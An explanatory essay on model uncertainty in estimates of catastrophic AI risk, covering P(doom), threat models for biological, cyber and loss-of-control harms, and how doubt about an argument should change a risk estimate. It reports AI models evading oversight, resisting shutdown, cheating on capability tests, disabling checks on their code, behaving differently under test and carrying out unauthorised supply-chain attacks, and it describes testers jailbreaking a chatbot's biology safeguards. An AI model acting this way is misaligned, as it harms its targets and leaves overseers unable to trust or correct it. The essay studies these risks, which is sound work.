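# Model uncertainty in estimates of catastrophic AI risk

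## What is model uncertainty, and what does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the account behind an estimate includes the causes that matter and connects them correctly. This doubt can remain even when every number in the account is exact. In artificial intelligence, it mainly affects estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. People now state such estimates in public, although no such catastrophe has happened and researchers disagree about how one would unfold. "Model" here means a model of the risk, not an AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use "risk model" where they can to distinguish the two.

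These estimates reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

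P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for someone's degree of belief that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or control. The word "catastrophe" alone also covers events humanity could recover from, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population.

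In March 2026, half a year before Hubinger's post, Geoffrey Irving had instead emphasized uncertainty about how AI will develop. Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* that people should have a lot of model uncertainty about this. Progress might stall for a good while, or it might meet no serious obstacle, and he thought anyone who is 99% sure either way is probably wrong.

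### Threat models

A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, the steps by which it would happen, and what could stop it. A threat scenario is one course of events that the threat model allows. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes its scenarios by the tasks an attacker would give the AI, the capabilities they would exploit, and the other tools they might combine with it.

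Irving named three catastrophic risks on which the institute concentrates: biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control.

The threat model for biological weapons starts with a person or group that wants to kill many people but lacks the skill. An AI system supplies part of the missing expertise. They must still obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, and each step can fail. Developers can make systems refuse dangerous requests and restrict the most capable ones to vetted users, and governments can prepare for pandemics whatever their origin. Scenarios under this threat model include a lone biologist working from a known virus and a well-funded team designing something new.

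A large-scale cyberattack also starts with people who mean harm, but every step happens on computers. Attackers direct AI systems to find flaws in software, break into the networks that run power grids or hospitals, and shut them down faster than defenders can respond. Better security is the main barrier, along with the same limits on who may use the strongest systems.

In the threat model for loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them, so harm can occur without anyone intending it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the usual steps, in which a system evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. In another variant, AI helps build stronger versions of itself before people understand what they have. The barriers are monitoring, isolated test environments, and training that removes the bad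 behaviour instead of hiding it. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that loss of control is more closely linked to cyberattack than to biology. He also said that people in government and elsewhere have challenged this threat model, and that the institute runs experiments partly to clarify it.

Some specialists would object to the label. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reserve "threat modelling" for cases that usually involve an adversary who intends harm, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same point, that some AI risks have no clear threat actor. The objection is historically fair, since the term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. But Irving's looser usage is common in AI safety, and it lets one term cover all three cases.

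A threat model does not have to contain numbers. Touzet and colleagues split risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Someone can build a good scenario without having a good way to estimate the risk.

### A credence is not a frequency

An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at one in a thousand has counted houses and fires, so that probability is a frequency or an estimate of one. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a credence above 0.1 in the claim that AI will kill everyone within ten years.

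The two often go together, because someone who has seen the fire records will base their credence on them. There are no such records for AI. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Nor does anyone have a formula to use in place of the missing data, which is a central complaint in Wright (2026), *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and has himself given an estimate of 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

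A credence can still be better or worse. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred different events, about ten of them should happen. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying their forecasts to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened.

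Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that listeners tend to miss the difference between the two kinds of number. Most everyday percentages, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from a known procedure, so people assume that an expert's percentage does too. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

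*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) partly defends people who guess at the probability of AI catastrophe. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 also lacked large statistical trials. The paper calls the contrast with AI a difference of degree. That seems right, but the difference is large, because the shuttle had already flown two dozen times and engineers could inspect the parts that came back.

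### What a stated P(doom) leaves open

Two people who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% may have different outcomes in mind. Some mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A contributor to the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that the term "p(doom)" could refer to an AI takeover, human extinction, extinction because of a takeover, or the loss of all value. Some of these outcomes can happen without the others. *Quick polls on AGI doom* describes a future in which AI permanently takes power from humanity while human welfare rises rapidly. Many people concerned with the very long term would count that as an existential catastrophe, although nobody has died.

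Related terms are ambiguous too. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk", usually short for existential risk of any kind, to mean only extinction by AI, as he states at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Hubinger's numbers show how such definitions can affect estimates. Wright reports that Hubinger earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. Hubinger may have changed his mind since, but the earlier figure covered a wider class of outcomes and, as quoted, had no ten-year limit, so he could consistently hold both views.

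The time frame of an estimate is easily lost when others repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026, which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes those words and a few lines later restates them as "by 2030". The same date is in the headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger presumably puts even less of the risk in the early years. According to Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, he called the risk from present models low and said he worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising as AI builds smarter versions of itself.

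Then there is the technology. Some people state the chance of doom on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, and others fold in the chance that nobody does. Write D for doom and S for the arrival of superintelligence by some date. The two quantities are related by

P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S),

where P(D | S) is the probability of doom given that superintelligence arrives. Suppose a researcher puts P(D | S) at 20%, gives superintelligence an even chance of arriving by the date in question, and thinks the danger negligible without it. The overall figure is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The researcher could honestly report 20% or 10%, and a newspaper that printed one beside a colleague's other would have manufactured a disagreement.

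How people respond matters as much. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This prediction has two conditions, one about the technology and one about the human response, and leaving them out makes the claim much stronger. Irving said that the risk would fall a lot if the world deployed these systems only in the most tightly controlled settings, but that the world is not on track to do so. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to assume that people will keep behaving as they do now or to guess how much a warning would change their behavior. Partly for this reason, the contributor who objected to the ambiguity of P(doom) prefers narrower questions, such as how large the risk is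 if a responsible company has a three-year lead over its rivals.

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the structure

The estimate can go wrong in different ways even after the outcome, the date and the conditions are written down. The example of a footbridge makes these ways easier to see.

An engineer wants to know how often the crowd on a bridge will exceed its safe load of 100 tonnes. The engineer estimates that the heaviest load of the day averages 60 tonnes, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. If the loads follow a bell curve, the crowd is too heavy on about 0.4% of days. But nobody has weighed many crowds, and the true average might be 70 tonnes, which would raise the figure to 2.3%. This doubt about the values put into a model whose structure the engineer takes as given is called parameter uncertainty. To account for it, the engineer can run the calculation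 for a range of averages and report the range of results.

Now suppose the theory behind the design is wrong. The calculation treats the crowd as dead weight, but people on a swaying deck adjust their steps to the sway and push it further. London's Millennium Bridge swayed this way when it opened in June 2000, and it closed within days. No value for the average load would have revealed the problem, because the calculation left out how people respond to the sway. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the theory itself is right, and running the same calculation with more numbers does not reduce it.

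Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, illustrate the same division with an asteroid that might hit the Earth. Its position, velocity and mass are parameters, while model uncertainty concerns whether the analyst can ignore its inner structure or the pull of the other planets. Ord and colleagues find this division too crude, because the background theory can also be wrong and someone can make an arithmetic mistake. For asteroids, the analyst can rely on Newton's or Einstein's theory. Nobody has a comparable theory for deriving a model of advanced AI, so doubts about the theory and doubts about the model tend to be hard to separate.

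Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. It is aleatoric if it comes from chance in the process itself, and epistemic if it comes from lack of knowledge. The number of people crossing the bridge varies by chance from day to day, so uncertainty about the load on a given day is partly aleatoric. The engineer's uncertainty about the average load is epistemic. Weighing crowds for a month would reduce it, but the daily variation would remain. Model uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from not knowing whether the design theory is right, and parameter uncertainty is often epistemic too.

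A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the throw of a die to illustrate both sources of uncertainty, ignorance and randomness. A player has seen only three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. Looking at the other three would remove the ignorance, but the throw would still be random. The brief argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk.

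The parameters in a numerical model of AI risk are easy to name. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses three types: how often someone starts a given sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed, and how much harm results. For biological weapons, these might be the number of groups that try in a year, their chance of success, and the number of deaths. An analyst can be badly wrong about all three and still have the right threat model. The deeper doubt is whether the sequence itself is right, or whether the harm would come about in a way that nobody has modeled. According to Jackson and colleagues, researchers dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

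A credence combines all of this into one number. A 10% from a well-tested model looks the same as a 10% that means "unlikely, but I cannot rule it out". Axios observed in September 2026 that people inside an AI company can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would accept such odds from a plane or a drug.

One question is how to think about a danger when the model of it is in doubt. Irving's advice on loss of control was to keep a good deal of model uncertainty and think through the details anyway, though this is hard to do. Another question is whether to put a probability on the danger. Hubinger does. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes that the chance is above zero but has said that he never knew how to put an exact number on it. Irving declined to give a number while he was a civil servant. Seven months later, out of government, he put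 the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), adding that he was "not claiming precision".

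## Why are researchers unsure how an AI catastrophe would happen?

Much of the doubt about AI threat models exists because researchers can observe today's AI systems but can't reliably predict what much more capable ones will do. They also don't know how fast the technology will advance or how people will respond to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which over 100 independent experts advised, separates AI risks that already cause documented harm from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. Cyberattacks with AI already cause such harm, but no AI system has yet escaped human control on a catastrophic scale, so any account of how that would happen is an extrapolation.

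### Weak theory

AI developers mostly find out what a system does by training it and then testing it, whereas a structural engineer can calculate how far a beam will bend before anyone loads it. Irving told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that understanding of how to align advanced systems is very weak. The leading companies have chosen quite different techniques for blocking misuse and for shaping a model's character, and no theory shows which will keep working in stronger systems.

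Weak theory mostly leaves researchers unsure whether the barriers in a threat model would hold. Suppose a developer catches a model deceiving its users in tests and trains it until the deception stops. The test results would look the same whether the model had become honest or still deceived users in situations the training did not cover. In the second case, the training would have removed the warning sign but not the danger. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the risk from misaligned systems comes from this cycle of finding bad behaviour and training it away, because the methods remove only some of the behaviour and whatever remains may share a single cause. He was also unsure about his own worry, since the training might generalise well enough to deal with most of the problem. He said that with current methods, nobody could be confident that the companies' plan would work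 until after it had worked.

Some relevant theory comes from computational complexity, which studies how hard problems are to solve and to check. In that field, the defender usually wins if the defender can design the rules. Irving takes this as a reason to think that alignment has a solution. He concedes that practical computer security often feels nothing like the theory, and that people might not find the solution in time. A theoretical result of this kind can show that alignment is possible without showing whether anyone is on course to achieve it.

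Researchers are unsure partly because few people have studied some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. For example, an AI agent that runs for weeks and keeps notes for itself could start out well but drift into lasting bad behaviour. Irving said that people had spent about ten person-years at most on understanding such drift. Drift calls for different barriers than a model that was deceptive from the start. Wiping the agent's notes every day might stop it from drifting, but would do little about deceptiveness built in by training.

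Tests also measure models less directly than they seem to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power testers let it use, and that raising the limit changes how fast the field appears to progress. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability tests. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

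### Will good behaviour carry over to stronger systems?

The leading companies have broadly similar plans for keeping advanced AI under control. They train models to have a good character. They use models to help supervise models, so that supervision can keep pace as the work becomes too hard for people to check. They also monitor the results closely and correct the problems they find. Irving told Reed that this could work, but that all the evidence for it comes from models that are still below human level in important respects.

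He expects a "phase shift" once models pass that level. Supervisors can reward good work and spot bad work as long as they understand it. After that, they can only reward what looks good to them, and the work a model learns to produce may or may not actually be good. No existing data comes from models past that level.

The phase shift does not require a sudden leap in the technology. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution in March that he expects stronger models to stay uneven, much better at some things than at others. He compared them to the best players of the board game Go, who have weaknesses against one another but would all beat him, a fairly strong amateur, every time. A model could improve steadily, still have weak areas relative to its own strengths, and end up beyond anyone's ability to check. Presumably this would happen earlier in some fields than in others.

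Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the opposite view when he and Irving discussed the question at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. According to Irving, Amodei thought a developer could train a model on plenty of good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to generalise. Irving believes many people at the AI companies still trust generalisation more than he does.

Irving's distrust comes partly from Sparrow, a chatbot he helped build at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. Then they trained it on some poetry so that it could write poems too. Sparrow still answered factual questions without racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems. The good behaviour it had learned for one kind of task did not carry over to another.

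The story supports a narrower claim than the one about superintelligence, because Sparrow faced a new kind of task but did not become more capable than its supervisors. Its failure was also obvious to anyone who read the poems, so the team could change the data and try again. Irving accepts that better models generalise better, which is much of what Amodei's side needs for its argument, but he thinks developers rely on this too heavily. The evidence that generalisation improves with scale is also limited, because it comes from models that people could still check.

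The dispute matters because a developer may not get another attempt after a serious enough alignment failure. When a capability experiment fails, the developer gets a weak model, notices, and tries again. Irving therefore wants stronger evidence before the transition than developers have so far needed from trial and error. His new research organisation, Resolution, plans to look for it with mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the problems expected above human level. These experiments have their own model uncertainty, since researchers have to decide which features of superintelligence the small version must share.

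The two views imply different threat models for loss of control. If good behaviour generalises, a catastrophe requires some further failure, such as a careless developer or a thief who retrains a stolen model. If it does not, a careful company could cause a catastrophe just by following its normal plan. Irving also suspects an "evaporative cooling effect" around belief in generalisation. He presumably means that people who doubt it tend to leave the companies, so those who remain are, as a group, more confident than the evidence warrants.

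### Progress may stall or run fast

In autumn 2025 AISI tried to list what stood between existing systems and AI that could automate most intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop. They counted eight limitations. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of the work, describes them under six headings:

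- Tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers can train a model on mathematics because they can mark the answers, but the effects of a strategic decision may take years to appear.
- Tasks that take people a long time. People still had the advantage on work of more than a few hours.
- Complex environments. When Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine, the business made no profit.
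- Reliability. Models made things up, often with confidence, and small errors add up over a long task.
- Adaptability. Models did not go on learning from experience on the job, as an employee does, and some experts thought AGI impossible without this.
- Original insight. AI agents that tried to write scientific papers mostly recycled old ideas or pursued uninteresting ones.

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, will finish a hundred-step task without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A modest gain in accuracy per step, or some ability to notice mistakes, therefore greatly improves performance on long tasks. An obstacle like this can seem lasting for years and then be overcome quickly.

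Heitmann and colleagues mostly interviewed people who think larger versions of current models could reach AGI, and AISI warns that the interviewees' answers do not represent the full range of expert opinion. Someone who thinks AGI needs a fundamentally new method would have drawn up a longer list. Even among those interviewed, it was unclear how much of the remaining progress would come from more computing power and how much from new research ideas.

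The list quickly became outdated. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that for most of 2025 developers had already been training models on work that can't be marked automatically, partly by having models criticise their own answers. As a result, models became much better at judging a biology experiment from a photograph. By December 2026 OpenAI's strongest model could spend most of a day trying to break into a computer network on its own, forming and testing hypotheses. At least in computer security, long tasks and original problem-solving no longer look like firm obstacles. Irving told Reed that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he allowed that it might take ten to twenty.

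AISI's own measurements show how hard it is to estimate the pace of progress. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without help. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, it estimated in November 2025 that cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate multiplies task length by 8 and the second by about 34. The gap between them is parameter uncertainty, since both rates assume exponential growth. But the next models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above even the steeper curve, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump, which leaves doubt about whether the curve is the right model at all.

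The speed of AI progress matters to every threat model because it determines which defences are in place when a dangerous system arrives. Irving describes the usual plan for biological and cyber misuse as using safeguards on the models to delay attackers while governments prepare for pandemics and companies repair their software. Much of that work could be finished if progress stalls for ten years, but if models improve several-fold in a year, the safeguards may fail before the other defences are ready.

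### People's response

Threat models also depend on how people react, which no test of an AI system can measure. In 2025, models from every major developer did suspicious things, such as acting deceptively or disabling the checks on their own code. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that the main response was to keep training stronger models while also doing some work on defences. This is evidence against assuming that developers will stop at the first clear warning, but there is also evidence against assuming no reaction at all. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Over the following months, software makers released security fixes at record rates, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

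Governments could do far more. Irving described to Reed options ranging from national defences against cyberattack and disease, through a pause of a few months just before a company trains a dangerous model, to a treaty that slows development in several countries. He thought that fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could slow AI down substantially if they agreed to. Having so few decision-makers makes the response harder to forecast, because a single meeting may determine what they decide, whereas analysts can often predict the average behaviour of millions of consumers from past data.

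Their decision would also depend on evidence that may come late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. So the people who could change the outcome rely on the same doubtful threat models as the analysts trying to predict what those people will do.

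### Cyberattacks: incidents and tests

The evidence is better for large-scale cyberattack than for the other two catastrophic threats that AISI studies. Testers can build a realistic network and let a model attack it without hurting anyone, and real attackers leave traces that investigators can examine.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest such test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak path that AISI had planted for models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on an outside machine with a connection to the network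 but no login details. AISI told the models to gain control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password, but gave them no advice on how to do it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network on all 12 runs and its GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

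AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in April. By December, a model could take over a much more secure network without human help. Threat models that assume such a break-in requires a team of skilled people are therefore out of date.

The results do not show how the same attack would go against a defended organisation. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. AISI points out that better tools or a human partner could make the models more successful. Shutting down a country's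 hospitals would still take much more than stealing a password.

More runs would not remove these doubts. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred more runs would reduce this parameter uncertainty, but they would not show what happens when defenders notice the attack and cut the connection, because the test does not include defenders.

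The test also provided a small example of model uncertainty. A mistake in the router's setup let the AI models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The specialists who designed and reviewed the network missed this mistake, even though they understood the network more completely than anyone understands a national power grid.

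Other tests suggest there are still limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in trials on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated elite, the top category.

Evidence from real attacks has changed within months. In September 2026 officials and companies were patching heavily, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, the attacks were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

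The field reports and the December test point to different threat scenarios. In the attacks the NCSC has seen, many people use cheap tools to exploit old weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. Zero Energy makes it plausible that a few attackers with the strongest models could find new ways into networks that follow good practice. Patching helps a great deal against attacks on old weaknesses but much less against attackers who find new ones. A week after its November report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it told all organisations that progress in frontier models has changed their calculation of risk.

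### Biological misuse: good evidence about one step

Nobody can ethically test a biological attack from beginning to end, so researchers test the part where AI would supply missing expertise. Some tests compare a model's answers with those of specialists. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, compares how well models and experts with doctorates write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Uplift studies measure how much better people do with an AI system than without one. The slowest and most realistic tests have a person work in a physical laboratory with a model's help.

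The results so far suggest that the need for expertise has become a weaker barrier. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, which summarises the trends report, reports that laboratories have confirmed that protocols written by AI can work, and that models were up to 90% more effective than human experts at troubleshooting failed experiments. These results are for models from 2025 and probably understate what current ones can do. However, the 90% figure is the best case, and troubleshooting an ordinary experiment is different from producing a weapon in secret.

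Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that laboratory experiments also take too long to run before a company releases a model. AISI runs them separately and uses the results to calibrate quicker tests, such as conversations in which experts probe what the model knows. The quick tests can substitute for the experiments as long as the relationship between their results stays the same from one model to the next, which the institute can check only after the fact.

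Safeguards are another uncertain barrier. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's testers used an automated attack to make a chatbot give instructions for a biological weapon, which it had at first refused to do. Irving said in March that the institute had broken the safeguards of every model it had attacked, although this was taking longer and so probably stopped some people. Developers of specialised biology models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this works for protein models, but that someone who downloads such a model may be able to reverse the effect with further training.

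Laboratory studies can show how much an AI model helps with the science, but they don't measure the practical steps that come after it. AI could raise the risk a lot if lack of expertise stopped most would-be attackers, but even an excellent AI tutor would change little if most would have failed at a later step anyway. The rest of the threat model depends on intelligence about would-be attackers, most of which is secret.

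### Loss of control: precursors without a precedent

There has never been a catastrophe in which people permanently lost control of an AI system, but this is weak evidence that there won't be one. Until recently, probably no system could resist people for long, so such a catastrophe would have been unlikely whether or not advanced systems are dangerous. Its continued absence would be stronger evidence once systems are capable enough that a dangerous one could cause it.

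In 2026, some AI models acted outside their instructions. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In a routine test at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on.

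AISI then tested for the same behaviour where it could do no damage. It asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a security test in which another AI system simulated everything, including the targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, because they wanted to see what the model would attempt by itself.

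These incidents make it hard to dispute one step of the threat model, that AI systems sometimes act against the wishes of the people running them. The reason they do so is less clear. Someone had told each model to complete a hacking test, and a model that pursues its task too single-mindedly would behave in much the same way as one that seeks power for its own sake, though the single-minded model would probably stop when the task ended. In every incident, people could still regain control.

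There is less evidence about the later steps. Irving said in March that models were worse at copying themselves between machines than at hacking or biology, though they were improving at all three. He added that many scenarios require the AI to persuade people to help it, because too little of the world is connected for hacking alone to work. Analysts who leave out persuasion are therefore testing a different threat model from his. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, the international report of February 2026 found that systems at that time lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Models have advanced a good deal since then, so that finding may be out of date.

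In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the support for loss-of-control scenarios as "weak plausibility" and recommended continued monitoring of the abilities they would require. That rating seems fair, since there is some evidence for the early steps of the threat model and almost none for the last. Governments have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

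## How much should doubt about an argument change the estimate it gives?

An analyst who works through a threat model and arrives at a probability has found how likely the catastrophe is if the reasoning is right. Ord and colleagues argue that anyone who uses the number should also allow for the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

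P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The analyst supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader also needs P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, and P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if it is not. An unsound argument for low risk can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) may also be low.

Suppose scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. A reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that their argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens adds only about one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the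 scientists' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly turn out to have been flawed.

Likewise, when scientists call a disaster impossible, they have shown that P(X | A) is zero, which doesn't change the second half of the formula.

### How often arguments fail

One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the scientists' argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even this higher rate is a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed.

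For a closer estimate, Ord and colleagues split A into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for the path of an asteroid but not for an electron in an atom. If calculation errors are no more likely with a bad theory than with a good one, then

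P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Someone who is 95% sure of each part should therefore trust the whole argument only about 86%.

Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric.

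A model can fail even when its theory is good. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth, by contrast, was a failure of theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat.

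These error rates come from medicine and the physical sciences, so they don't translate directly into a value of P(A) for AI. Most estimates of AI risk involve little arithmetic, so calculation errors are presumably the least of their problems. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how confident an assessor can be in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. They took a small piece of one, the argument that a model could not give much help to cyberattackers. It had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, an assessor would have to be 99.3% confident in each part. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be very hard, especially for parts that depend on judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

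### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, physicists had to respond publicly to fears that it could produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the chance of such a disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. It based this estimate on the observation that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars.

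Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The safety case did have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody could observe a world where the planet had not survived. After correcting for this, they still found a very low risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

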